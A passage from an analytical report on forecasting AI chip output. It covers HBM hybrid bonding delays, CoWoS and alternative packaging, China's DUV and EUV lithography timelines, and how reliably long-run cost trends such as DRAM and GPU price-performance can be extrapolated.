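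Hybrid bonding is already used in high-volume production of logic chips. TSMC uses it to stack the processor dies in AMD's MI300 AI accelerators, and Intel uses it in a server processor that began shipping in the first half of 2026. Hybrid bonding is unproven for HBM, where each stack needs a dozen or more good bonds instead of one or two.

#### From HBM4 to HBM5, or later

In May 2025 Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4, while SK Hynix kept it as a backup. But the HBM4 standard allows stacks of 775 micrometres, up from 720, which leaves enough room for 16 layers with microbumps. In July 2026, TechNews' *JEDEC 放寬 HBM 厚度規範，傳三星、SK 海力士延後導入混合鍵合技術* (2026) reported that both companies might skip hybrid bonding in HBM4 for this reason. The next candidate was HBM4E, an improved version of HBM4. On 23 August SK Hynix said it did not expect the technique to be ready for that either,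 which left HBM5 as the earliest generation. Four days later, Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reported that problems with process control and cost threatened the HBM5 date as well. ("Dishing" is what happens when polishing hollows out the soft copper pads.)

Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* (2026) gives 2028–2029 as the approximate date for HBM5, so the expected date moved back by at least two years in fifteen months. The new step is technically difficult, but memory makers also need it less than they expected, unlike the chipmakers who waited for EUV. They may postpone it again, since the industry is discussing a height limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-layer stacks. At 900 micrometres, each layer would have 45 micrometres, nearly as much as in today's 16-layer stacks.

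Denser dies are another substitute. Samsung's HBM4E holds 48 gigabytes in 12 layers, while SK Hynix's HBM4 needs 16 layers to hold the same amount. According to Centrum.cz's *HBM4E od Samsungu prošly kvalifikačními testy Nvidie*, which cites a Korean newspaper, Samsung's version passed Nvidia's qualification tests at the end of September 2026, though nobody has reported contracts or a date for mass production. Chip designers can also put more stacks in each package. TSMC expects packages to hold 20 to 24 stacks by the end of the decade, compared with eight in Blackwell.

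These alternatives make it unlikely that a forecast for 2030 would fail because of hybrid bonding alone. They offer less assurance for later years. Micron's engineer saw a good path to 16 layers but "still a lot of work to be done" beyond that, and taller stacks trap more heat. Samsung and Micron are also developing memory that sits directly on top of the processor. Samsung's design goal for its version, zHBM, is eight times the performance of HBM4E, but cooling memory on top of a chip that gives off around 1,000 watts is a severe problem.

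### Larger packages

TSMC has expanded CoWoS capacity quickly. The midpoints of the analyst ranges collected by Epoch AI rise from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, a factor of 2.2 a year. 聯合新聞網's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營* cites analysts who expect 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, which would slow growth to a factor of 1.4 a year after 2026. Other near-term estimates are higher. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports a target of 227,000 as early as 2027.

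AI chip output grows more slowly than wafer output because each package is getting larger. If the next generation needs twice the area, twice as many wafers yield the same number of packages. Each package may do more computing, but a forecaster who multiplies wafer growth by performance growth per package counts the larger area twice. Testing also takes longer, reportedly three to four times as long for Blackwell as for the previous generation, and possibly up to seven times as long for Rubin.

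#### Panels and bridges

Square panels could produce far more large packages per production run than round wafers, because large squares fit badly on a circle. The CoWoS limit of six printable areas corresponds to a square about 72 mm on a side. At most eight such squares fit in straight rows on a 300 mm wafer. A square panel 300 mm on a side holds sixteen, though its area is only 27% larger.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS*, reported in June that TSMC was speeding up its panel version of CoWoS. The nearest firm date involves a different company and kind of chip. AMD plans to use a panel process from the packaging company Powertech for its Venice server processors in the second half of 2027. Panels are a new shape, so like 450 mm wafers they need new handling and processing machines. But only packaging plants have to change, and TSMC can keep adding CoWoS lines if panels are late.

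Intel's alternative to CoWoS, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, the board beneath the package, only where neighbouring dies need dense connections. CoWoS instead places a large sheet of silicon wiring under the chips. EMIB-T adds vertical connections through the bridges. According to the DIGITIMES forecast, Amazon will use an existing version of EMIB for some of its Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google will adopt EMIB-T for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028.

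TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports analysts' estimates that EMIB-T capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2028 figure is about a sixth of TSMC's planned CoWoS capacity, so EMIB-T could relieve a shortage but could not replace CoWoS if CoWoS ran into problems. A TPU designed for EMIB-T also could not move to CoWoS at the last minute, because its designers would have to redo the package and find free capacity.

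#### Glass substrates

Today's substrates are mostly organic, made of layers of resin and glass fibre. They expand more than silicon when they heat up, so a large package can warp and break its connections. A solid glass core stays flatter and can expand at close to the same rate as silicon, but glass cracks easily, especially around the thousands of holes that carry the wiring through it.

In September 2023 Intel announced that it would offer glass substrates in the second half of the decade. AI chips in volume production still use organic ones. If glass is late, designers can stiffen the package, limit its size or divide the work between two smaller packages. The last option makes communication between dies slower and less energy-efficient, so the chips achieve a smaller share of their peak speed.

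### Optical links inside the package

Electrical signals fade quickly in copper wires at high data rates. For longer distances, data centres convert them into light in modules that plug into the edge of the equipment, but the signals first have to cross many centimetres of circuit board. Co-packaged optics moves the converter into the same package as the chip, which cuts most of that distance and much of the power.

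Nvidia announced its first network switches with co-packaged optics in March 2025, with one family due later that year and another in 2026. A switch only passes data between processors, so success there would not prove that co-packaged optics work in AI processors, whose packages are hotter and contain expensive memory. Technicians can swap a failed plug-in module in minutes but cannot easily replace a converter inside a package. Keeping the lasers, which are prone to failure, outside the package partly solves this problem.

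Copper cables and plug-in modules already work as substitutes. A delay would mainly increase power use and limit how many processors can work closely together. It would hardly change a forecast that counts only peak operations per chip.

### 3D DRAM

HBM stacks finished memory dies, whereas 3D DRAM would stack memory cells within a single die, as 3D NAND already does for flash. DRAM cells are harder to stack than flash cells because most DRAM designs need a capacitor in every cell to hold the charge.

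Micron's version has no launch date. In Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM*, the company lists two generations of 3D DRAM but calls them a "parallel path" that it will take when cost and performance justify it. Until then, it plans to keep using flat cells. Its next process is due in mass production in the second half of 2027 and should store about 25% more bits in the same area. Three such improvements would nearly double density (1.25³ ≈ 1.95).

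That substitute has unproven steps of its own. The next process relies on bonding wafers together, and the one after that on High-NA EUV, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron details ambitious DRAM and NAND roadmap*. Samsung and SK Hynix are instead pursuing a more compact flat cell called 4F², which Micron has abandoned. Micron's technology chief called the 4F² cell's density advantage "a bit of a myth", according to Asianet Newsable's *Micron Says Rival DRAM Design Has ‘Fundamental Problems’*. He has an interest in that view, but with companies taking different routes, DRAM progress at least does not depend on a single one.

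### Too little capacity, or a step that does not work?

A forecast may list both a CoWoS shortage and a hybrid bonding delay as "packaging constraints", but the two call for different estimates. CoWoS is a proven process, so when TSMC runs short, it orders more machines and knows roughly what they will produce. Those machines reportedly used to arrive in three to six months and now take as long as eight. TSMC is also reportedly considering a price increase of up to 20%, though it has not confirmed this. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make some of the silicon wiring layers, starting in the first half of 2028. A forecaster can use these delivery times and start dates to estimate when the shortage will ease.

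Increasing HBM supply takes longer because memory makers have to build factories. Micron expects its new HBM packaging plant in Singapore to start producing around 2027, and SK Hynix plans to open one in Indiana in 2028. Micron said in October that supply could stay tight for at least two years. Fear of a glut may also slow expansion. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists overcapacity among the risks of the current investment.

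Spending more money has a much less predictable effect on a step that does not yet work. For example, buying more of the EUV machines of 2012, which had dim light sources, would not have made EUV affordable. Nobody knows when engineers will solve such a problem, so building times can't be used to set an upper limit on the delay.

| Step | Promised date | Status in late 2026 | Substitute route |
|---|---|---|---|
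| CoWoS | Already in volume | Proven, too little capacity | EMIB, other packaging companies |
| HBM with microbumps | Already in volume | Proven, too little capacity | Less memory per chip |
| Hybrid bonding in HBM | HBM4, now HBM5 (about 2028–2029) or later | Samples, first production system reportedly ordered | Microbumps, denser dies, taller stacks |
| Panel packaging | Second half of 2027 for an AMD server processor | In development at TSMC | CoWoS on wafers |
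| EMIB-T | First half of 2028 for Google's TPU v9 | Planned, capacity small | CoWoS, after a redesign |
| Glass substrates | Second half of the 2020s (Intel) | Not in volume for AI chips | Organic substrates |
| Optics in the package | 2025–2026 for Nvidia's switches | Unproven for AI processors | Copper and plug-in modules |
| 3D DRAM | None from Micron | In development | More generations of flat DRAM |

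The two kinds of shortage can also overlap. If a new, larger package has a yield of 70% and the old one had 90%, the same production line delivers 22% fewer working packages. Buyers would see an ordinary shortage and the supplier would order more machines, although part of the problem was technical. To separate the two causes, a forecaster needs both the number of wafers and the number of good packages per wafer, and TSMC publishes neither.

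## Can China's AI chip output be forecast while its own EUV machines are unproven?

A forecaster can estimate China's AI chip output up to about 2030, within a wide range, because Chinese factories will almost certainly depend on older lithography machines until then. Estimates for the later 2030s depend mostly on when China gets its own EUV machines, and published dates range from 2027 to 2044. Forecasters do disagree, but much of that range arises because they are predicting different events.

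Outside China, a chipmaker that needs EUV buys the machine from ASML, and a chip designer whose manufacturer is late can turn to another one. Export controls have closed both routes for Huawei, the main company behind China's push to make its own chips. Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and ASML says in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (Reuters, 2025) that it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) reports that the US government was concerned in June 2026 that one might have reached China anyway. ASML denied shipping one.

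### 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes its most advanced chips on a 7 nm process, using immersion machines and multiple patterning. TSMC's first 7 nm process used the same method in 2018, so the method is proven, but TSMC has since moved on to 2 nm. According to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, SMIC has been trying to make 5 nm chips but has apparently not reached a viable yield.

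The extra passes lower yield as well as taking time. According to ASML, a 7 nm chip takes 34 lithography steps with immersion, 25 more than with EUV. As an illustration, if each extra step ruined 1% of the dies, 78% would survive all 25 (0.99²⁵), and if each ruined 2%, 60% would. 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that Chinese factories can still make some advanced chips without EUV, but at higher cost and lower yield.

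SMIC does not publish the yield of its 7 nm process, and Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it receives, so any figure for either is an outside estimate. If the yield of large dies could be from 20% to 50%, and the number of wafers set aside for AI chips is known only to within a factor of two, the number of working dies is uncertain by a factor of five. Revenue gives a cruder comparison between companies. SMIC's revenue from all its chips was $8 billion in 2024, while TSMC's was $122 billion in 2025.

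AI chip designers outside China can get more logic wafers by outbidding other customers, but Huawei has no similar supply to bid for. Reuters' sources said export controls had constrained Huawei's production of advanced chips. Using more chips to make up for slower ones doesn't solve the problem, because it takes more of the same scarce wafers.

#### Imported and home-made immersion machines

Multiple patterning, the substitute for EUV, depends on imported machines. China bought about 180 deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines between 2021 and 2024, a category that includes immersion machines. It can still buy ASML's NXT:1980Di, a 2015 immersion model that can make 7 nm chips. A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would threaten this supply. Alliancy's *Champions européens* (2026) explains that the bill would give US allies 150 days to align their export rules with Washington's. If they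 did not, the United States would impose its own restrictions, which would also cover servicing of machines already installed in China. The bill could therefore reduce output from existing factories as well as stop new ones.

Potkin reported in July 2026 that China had begun making its own immersion DUV machines, with a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, leading production (*Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*). The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

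The number of machines delivered is a poor basis for forecasting output, because output also depends heavily on the quality of those machines. A hypothetical immersion machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour and runs 75% of the time makes 1.3 million exposures a year, enough for about 39,000 wafers at 34 exposures each. With 60 large dies per wafer and a yield of 30%, it could support about 700,000 working dies a year. At half the speed and a yield of 10%, it could support about 116,000. Both figures assume that the machine can align patterns well enough for 7 nm, which nobody has shown that Aishengna's machines can do.

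### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Former ASML engineers built the machine, partly from parts salvaged from older ASML machines. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

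Reuters' sources said the prototype lagged behind ASML's machines mainly because of its optics. ASML had help with optics from Zeiss, which made its mirrors. The prototype's salvaged parts are another reason for caution, since second-hand components cannot equip a whole industry.

Later news has been about parts of a machine. In autumn 2026 Langdao Silex, a start-up founded by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited but did not switch on a light source that it rated at over 15 watts. The company expects to take three to five years to commercialise it. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that nobody has verified the figure and that the company seems to have measured the light at the plasma, before the collecting mirror loses some of it. Chipmakers wanted 250 watts from ASML, measured after that mirror.

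Even if the 15-watt figure is accurate, it does little to show when production will start. ASML's demonstration machines had about 10 watts in 2007, and its customers' machines had up to 11 in 2012. Commercial products followed in 2019, so ASML's machines had similar power seven to twelve years before production.

*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) quotes two Korean materials scientists on why China might publicise prototypes that are far from production. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thinks China may want to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says that state-funded projects have to show results and that publicity attracts more money. Ahn also recalls a Chinese DUV machine that attracted attention several years ago, but he has yet to hear of it in mass production.

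### The AI Futures forecast

To avoid ambiguity, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI, defined two milestones by commercial use, so a working prototype would not count for either. The first is Chinese DUV machines "capable of 7 nm production entering large-scale commercial use". The second is the same step for Chinese EUV machines that can make chips at 5 nm or beyond.

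The method takes a period from the history of ASML or the wider industry and adds it to a Chinese starting date:

forecast date = Chinese starting date + years the same progress took elsewhere

One version compares whole industries from when each began developing the technology. The other matches China's best current machine to an older ASML machine and counts the years ASML needed from there. Each has an early and a late estimate.

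| Milestone | Chinese starting point | Historical comparison | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm DUV, industry | 2002, lithography firm SMEE founded | First DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 30 | 2032 |
| 7 nm DUV, industry | 2011, SMEE's first basic DUV machine | ASML's first such machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 27 | 2038 |
| 7 nm DUV, product | 2025, 28 nm prototype | ASML in 2007 to its 7 nm-capable machine (2015) | 8 | 2033 |
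| 7 nm DUV, product | 2025, 28 nm prototype | ASML in 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm (2018) | 11 | 2036 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | US EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 23 | 2038 |
| 5 nm EUV, industry | 2021, serious development begins | US EUV consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 23 | 2044 |
| 5 nm EUV, product | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | ASML's 2008 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 12 | 2037 |
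| 5 nm EUV, product | 2025, Shenzhen prototype | ASML's 2006 demonstration machine to TSMC's 5 nm (2020) | 14 | 2039 |

AI Futures treats the midpoint of each range as a median. The midpoints are 2035 and about 2034 for DUV, and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. AI Futures concludes that forecasts should start from the mid-2030s for DUV and the late 2030s for EUV, and that anyone who predicts a 2020s date for either needs strong reasons.

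It attaches no probabilities to these dates, so the range from 2037 to 2044 shows only how the result changes with the starting point and is not a confidence interval. Reuters reports that ASML had its first working prototype in 2001. Matching the Shenzhen machine to that prototype instead would move the product-level date to 2044.

ASML's history is also a biased sample, because ASML succeeded. Canon and Nikon tried to develop EUV and failed, and a method that uses only ASML's history gives no weight to the possibility that China's effort fails too. SMEE's record suggests that it could. SMEE was assigned to build a 90 nm DUV machine in 2002, had a prototype in 2011, and still has not sold any commercially.

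AI Futures also lists reasons why China could move faster than ASML did. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip ASML's experiments with xenon and go straight to tin droplets. Chinese companies can hire experienced people, obtain foreign parts and perhaps steal designs, and they have state funding and a much larger market for AI chips. AI itself may speed up the software and simulation work. But China's suppliers are less experienced, its domestic producers have less than 1% of the market for even the older DUV photoresists, and its chipmakers have avoided Chinese-made lithography machines whenever they could use ASML's.

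The advantages probably save the most time on the light source, since it caused much of ASML's delay and the solution is now public. They help less with mirrors, which are hard to make even when the design is known. Moving the forecast a few years earlier than the base rate seems reasonable, but moving it ten years earlier would require evidence from a factory.

The news about immersion machines came a month after this forecast and does not contradict it. AI Futures had already allowed for a 28 nm machine in mass production by 2027, from a company whose teams have since joined Aishengna. It expected that machine to resemble one ASML sold in 2009, so high-volume production at 7 nm would still take years of work.

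### What other forecasters were asked

In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked seven experts when China would develop an internationally competitive photolithography industry. AI Futures criticises this wording as vague. A machine could be usable in Chinese factories without being competitive abroad, and only its usability matters for China's chip output. The experts' ratings of the obstacles are more useful. They rated skilled people as the most important bottleneck, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined.

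RAND, a US research organisation, asked a much more precise question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024). Forecasters had to estimate the chance that a Chinese organisation would produce machines capable of at least 90 wafers an hour before 1 January 2030, excluding any used only for research, prototypes or demonstrations. When the question closed at the end of November 2024, their combined estimate was 45%. RAND had said it would not score the answers, so forecasters had less reason to be careful. The threshold is also close to the 85 wafers an hour that ASML's machines reached before any factory relied on them, so a machine could pass it and still be years from volume production.

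RAND also compared crowd forecasts with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing the group's. According to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly, *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), the experts were slightly more accurate than the crowd and put more weight on how little time China had. The accuracy finding can only apply to the questions about 2026, since nobody can score the ones about 2030 yet.

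The forecasting website Metaculus had the earliest dates. In August 2025, its median answer to *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023) was November 2027, and the middle half of the forecast ran from September 2025 to October 2030. By September, the median had moved to June 2027. Only 28 people had answered. AI Futures notes that the answer depends on the phrase "fully functional", which a single prototype might satisfy.

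Differences in wording explain only part of the gap between the forecasts. In September 2025 Metaculus also showed a 90% chance that a Chinese factory would have a volume production process using EUV before 2033, while AI Futures' earliest date for large-scale use is 2037. The Metaculus question does not specify 5 nm, but that explains little of the gap, because ASML's customers used EUV at 7 nm only a year before they used it at 5 nm. The question's title also allows for an imported machine, which matters only if export controls fail or end. Most of the remaining gap must come from disagreement about how fast China can progress. The 90% is also hard to reconcile with RAND's 45% chance of a capable machine before 2030, unless China makes a great deal of progress in the following three years.

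#### "Ten to fifteen years behind"

In 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, suggested that China was 10 to 15 years behind. If he meant that China needs another 10 to 15 years, it would begin 5 nm production with EUV between 2034 and 2039. If he meant that China reaches each stage 10 to 15 years after the leaders, who began such production in 2020, it would do so between 2030 and 2035. Fouquet gave the same range in November 2026, which makes the expected date two years later on the first reading but doesn't change it on the second. He also has a commercial interest, since ASML expects China to provide around 20% of its sales in 2026 and he argues that tighter controls would push China to develop rival machines.

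Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines. The EUV prediction isn't necessarily more optimistic than AI Futures' forecast, because ASML's EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019. China could have pre-commercial machines in 2030 and still not reach volume production until the late 2030s.

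Analysts at the bank UBS wrote in September 2026 that China's EUV technology seemed to be at a similar stage to ASML's in 2004, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports that they based this largely on patents for light sources and lasers, and judged China to be where ASML was 15 years before volume production. If China took as long as ASML did, it would reach volume production in 2041. UBS also expected China to be able to make immersion machines at scale within two to five years (2028 to 2031). This is earlier than AI Futures' dates for DUV, but UBS was predicting when China could build the machines, not when factories would use them to make 7 nm chips in volume.

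### Which event changes chip output?

The table puts the events in order. Each one is harder than the one before, and only the last two involve chips for sale.

| Event | Date or probability | How it could happen without many AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype produces EUV light | Early 2025 | It prints nothing |
| A prototype makes a working chip | 2028 (government goal), 2030 (people close to the project) | Most of the other chips on the wafer fail |
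| A machine can expose 90 wafers an hour | 45% before 2030 (RAND crowd, 2024) | It breaks down too often, or factories won't use it |
| A Chinese factory has a volume process using EUV | 90% before 2033 (Metaculus, 2025) | The process makes small phone chips |
| Factories use Chinese EUV at scale for 5 nm | 2037–2044 (AI Futures) | Memory or packaging runs short |

A forecaster who reads "China gets EUV in 2028" and raises Chinese output from 2029 has mistaken the second event for the last. The same mistake about ASML would have made the forecast about a decade too early.

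Even the last event would not immediately close China's gap with other countries. ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, and aims for more than 80 in 2027, on top of the hundreds already installed. AI Futures thinks Chinese demand could exceed 100 machines a year, but a new manufacturer would start by making far fewer.

A forecast that ends in 2030 can sensibly assume that Chinese EUV machines add no meaningful output. The large uncertainties are then SMIC's yield, the number of wafers it can process, and whether it can keep buying and servicing foreign machines. For 2035, a forecaster should make one estimate in which Chinese EUV machines produce chips in volume and one in which they don't, and give the first a fairly low weight. News that SMIC was running thousands of production wafers a month on a Chinese immersion machine would justify raising that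 weight more than another prototype would, because it would show that a Chinese toolmaker had completed the stage at which SMEE failed.

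## Does extrapolating the long-run trend avoid dependence on single steps?

Extrapolating a long-run trend makes a forecast less dependent on any one fabrication step, provided the forecast covers a broad quantity such as performance per dollar and extends no more than about ten years ahead. The forecast still depends on enough new steps arriving. AI chips increasingly need these steps because designers can't repeat several of the changes that recently made the chips faster.

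### Why a trend already allows for late steps

A growth rate measured over many years already reflects the delays and failures of those years. AI chips became cheaper per operation even though EUV was late, the move to 450 mm wafers failed and Intel's 10 nm process slipped by three years. The rate also reflects substitutes, such as multiple patterning, and the shift to parallel processing when clock frequency stopped rising. A forecaster who lowers this rate because the next step might be late is counting ordinary delays twice.

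Assessing the steps one at a time has its own bias, because a forecaster can only list known substitutes for each step. A forecaster who carefully studied 157 nm lithography in 2001 would have found serious problems with the lenses but would probably have missed immersion lithography, which replaced 157 nm within a few years. Experts can also be wrong together for a long time. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) notes that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

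### How well did trends predict other technologies?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected 10 to 39 years of yearly cost and production data for each of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. They tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to data from before a chosen past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened afterwards.

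The researchers compared six formulas. Under a generalised Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The other four formulas used annual production, a one-year lag or a combination of factors. One combination fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, and Moore's law did almost as well.

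The errors grew gradually with the forecast horizon. For example, the researchers used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The forecast used no information about how the panels would become cheaper.

#### A formula for the error

Farmer and Lafond worked out how large such errors should be. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. From only six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Their model treats progress as a steady trend with random shocks:

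log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Here the error is the difference between the actual and forecast logarithm of cost, and

- μ is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, which is negative when cost falls
- K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks
- τ is the number of years ahead
- m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate μ.

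The first term, τ, grows because shocks are permanent and accumulate. The second term comes from misjudging the growth rate. That mistake recurs every year of the forecast, so the resulting error grows with τ and its square grows with τ². More data reduces the second term but not the first. K is also estimated, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), a factor of 2 for m = 5 but only 1.06 for m = 36.

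DRAM makes a good example. Farmer and Lafond have 37 years of data on its cost, hence 36 yearly changes, with μ = −0.45 and K = 0.38. For a forecast ten years ahead:

forecast fall in cost = e^(0.45 × 10) ≈ 90 times

variance = 0.38² × (10 + 10²/36) ≈ 1.85

standard deviation = √1.85 ≈ 1.36, and e^1.36 ≈ 3.9

About two thirds of outcomes should therefore lie within a factor of 3.9 of the forecast, a range in which memory becomes 23 to 350 times cheaper.

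That range is too narrow. Squared errors in the hindcasts were about twice what this basic formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A version of the formula that allows for this matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. The table applies both versions to DRAM.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error, basic formula | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
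| 1 | 1.6 times | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.5 |
| 5 | 9.5 times | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 3.3 |
| 10 | 90 times | Factor of 3.9 | Factor of 6.2 |
| 20 | 8,100 times | Factor of 8.3 | Factor of 18 |

The same method gives a rough error for AI chips. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster improve more erratically, and their fitted line implies a K of about 0.28 for price-performance that grows by a factor of 1.4 a year. With 18 years of data, the corrected typical error after five years is a factor of 2.5. In the example based on Nesov's figures, the late step left compute 27% below the forecast, a factor of about 1.4. So knowing exactly how that step would turn out would remove only a small part of the uncertainty in a five-year forecast of price-performance.

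### What the tests leave out

Only four of the 53 technologies are computer hardware, and most are chemicals. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond removed include nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They used the full record to choose which technologies to remove, and a forecaster at the time could not have seen that record. This makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they were, though it matters less for computing, which had been improving for decades, than for a young technology.

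Forecasts more than 11 years ahead also tended to be too optimistic. Fewer technologies have records long enough to test such forecasts, so the size of the bias is uncertain. The data include sudden changes of trend, but Farmer and Lafond argue that these were too small and rare to make forecasting useless. That is true of the average technology, but a forecast for a single technology can still fail if its trend changes suddenly.

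The data also can't show what happens to a trend when production stops growing, the question that divided readers of *Slowdown After 2028*. Production grew exponentially in nearly all of the 62 cases, and Nagy and colleagues explain that Moore's law and Wright's law make almost the same forecast under that condition. Checking one forecast against the other helps little. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later tested both laws and found that their errors usually go in the same direction and are of similar size.

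The two laws' forecasts diverge quickly once production levels off. Suppose that output of AI chips has doubled every year while price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.4 a year. Both laws fit this history equally well. If output then stays flat, cumulative production takes two years to double, then another four, then another eight. After those 14 years, price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.4³ ≈ 2.7 under Wright's law, but 1.4¹⁴ ≈ 111 under Moore's.

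### When one component stops improving

DRAM density did break its trend. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) reports that bits per unit area used to double every 18 months, or grow about 100-fold in a decade, but only doubled in the most recent decade. *The pace of progress 4 years later* also puts the rate at around twofold a decade. The capacitors that store the bits are now nearly 100 times as tall as they are wide, according to SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania*.

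If cost per bit had fallen only as fast as density rose, the ten-year DRAM forecast above would have been wrong by a factor of 45. The corrected formula puts the chance of progress this slow or slower at about one in fifty. The comparison is rough because cost can fall without any gain in density.

Buyers of AI chips hardly noticed the slowdown in DRAM density, because memory makers stacked more dies. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that memory per GPU has grown 31.8% a year on models with HBM, or 16-fold over a decade. If density only doubles in that time, the other factor of eight has to come from using more silicon, which someone has to make and pay for. Across all of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, memory per dollar of GPU price grew only 9% a year, or 2.4-fold in a decade. The price of a GPU covers much more than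 memory, so it may be partly luck that this figure is close to DRAM's twofold gain. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated memory per GPU would have missed a slowdown that was visible in memory per dollar.

SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, has nearly stopped shrinking too. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that density improved 1.6 to 1.7 times between TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm generations, but the SRAM cell shrank by only 5% in the first 3 nm version. In the second version, N3E, the cell stayed the same size as in the 5 nm generation, at 0.021 square micrometres, according to WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022).

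The cell is still that size in TSMC's 2 nm process. Lapedus, in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, explains that TSMC nevertheless fitted 10% more memory into the same area. Its new gate-all-around transistors leak less relative to the current they carry, so more cells can share one wire and the supporting circuits take up less room. IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) reports that Intel's 18A process reaches the same density with the same cell size. The new transistor therefore allowed SRAM density to improve again, though by far less than logic density used to improve with a new generation.

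When one component stops shrinking, it limits the overall density gain more with each generation. If a chip is half logic and half SRAM by area, and each generation makes logic 1.65 times as dense but leaves SRAM unchanged, the same circuits fit into 80% of the original area after one generation, which makes the chip 1.25 times as dense overall. SRAM then fills 62% of the chip, so the next generation increases density by a factor of only 1.17. Designers can respond by using less SRAM or moving it to a separate die, but a trend line fitted to earlier generations would not predict the slowdown or these changes.

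### Which gains in GPUs can happen again?

According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, who studied 102 models, the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in 16-bit arithmetic grew 62% a year between 2007 and 2025, and speed per dollar grew 41% a year. They credit 16-bit hardware, Tensor Cores, and larger chips made of one or more dies, but do not estimate how much each contributed.

Nvidia's own figures can be used to roughly separate the sources of the gain in chip speed. To illustrate "Huang's law", Nvidia compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations a second, with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion, a gain of about 1,050 times in eight years, or 2.4 times a year. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so this change accounts for a factor of 4. The B200 figure also assumes that the chip can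 skip half of the numbers because they are zero (sparsity), which adds a factor of 2. The B200 has two dies, which adds another factor of 2. Dividing by all three leaves a gain of 66 times, or 1.7 times a year, and Tensor Cores account for part of that.

| Source of gain | What has happened | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number | From 32 to 16, 8 and 4 | At most two more halvings, with a loss of accuracy |
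| Sparsity | Up to twice the speed since 2020 | Depends on the data, and the first doubling can't be repeated |
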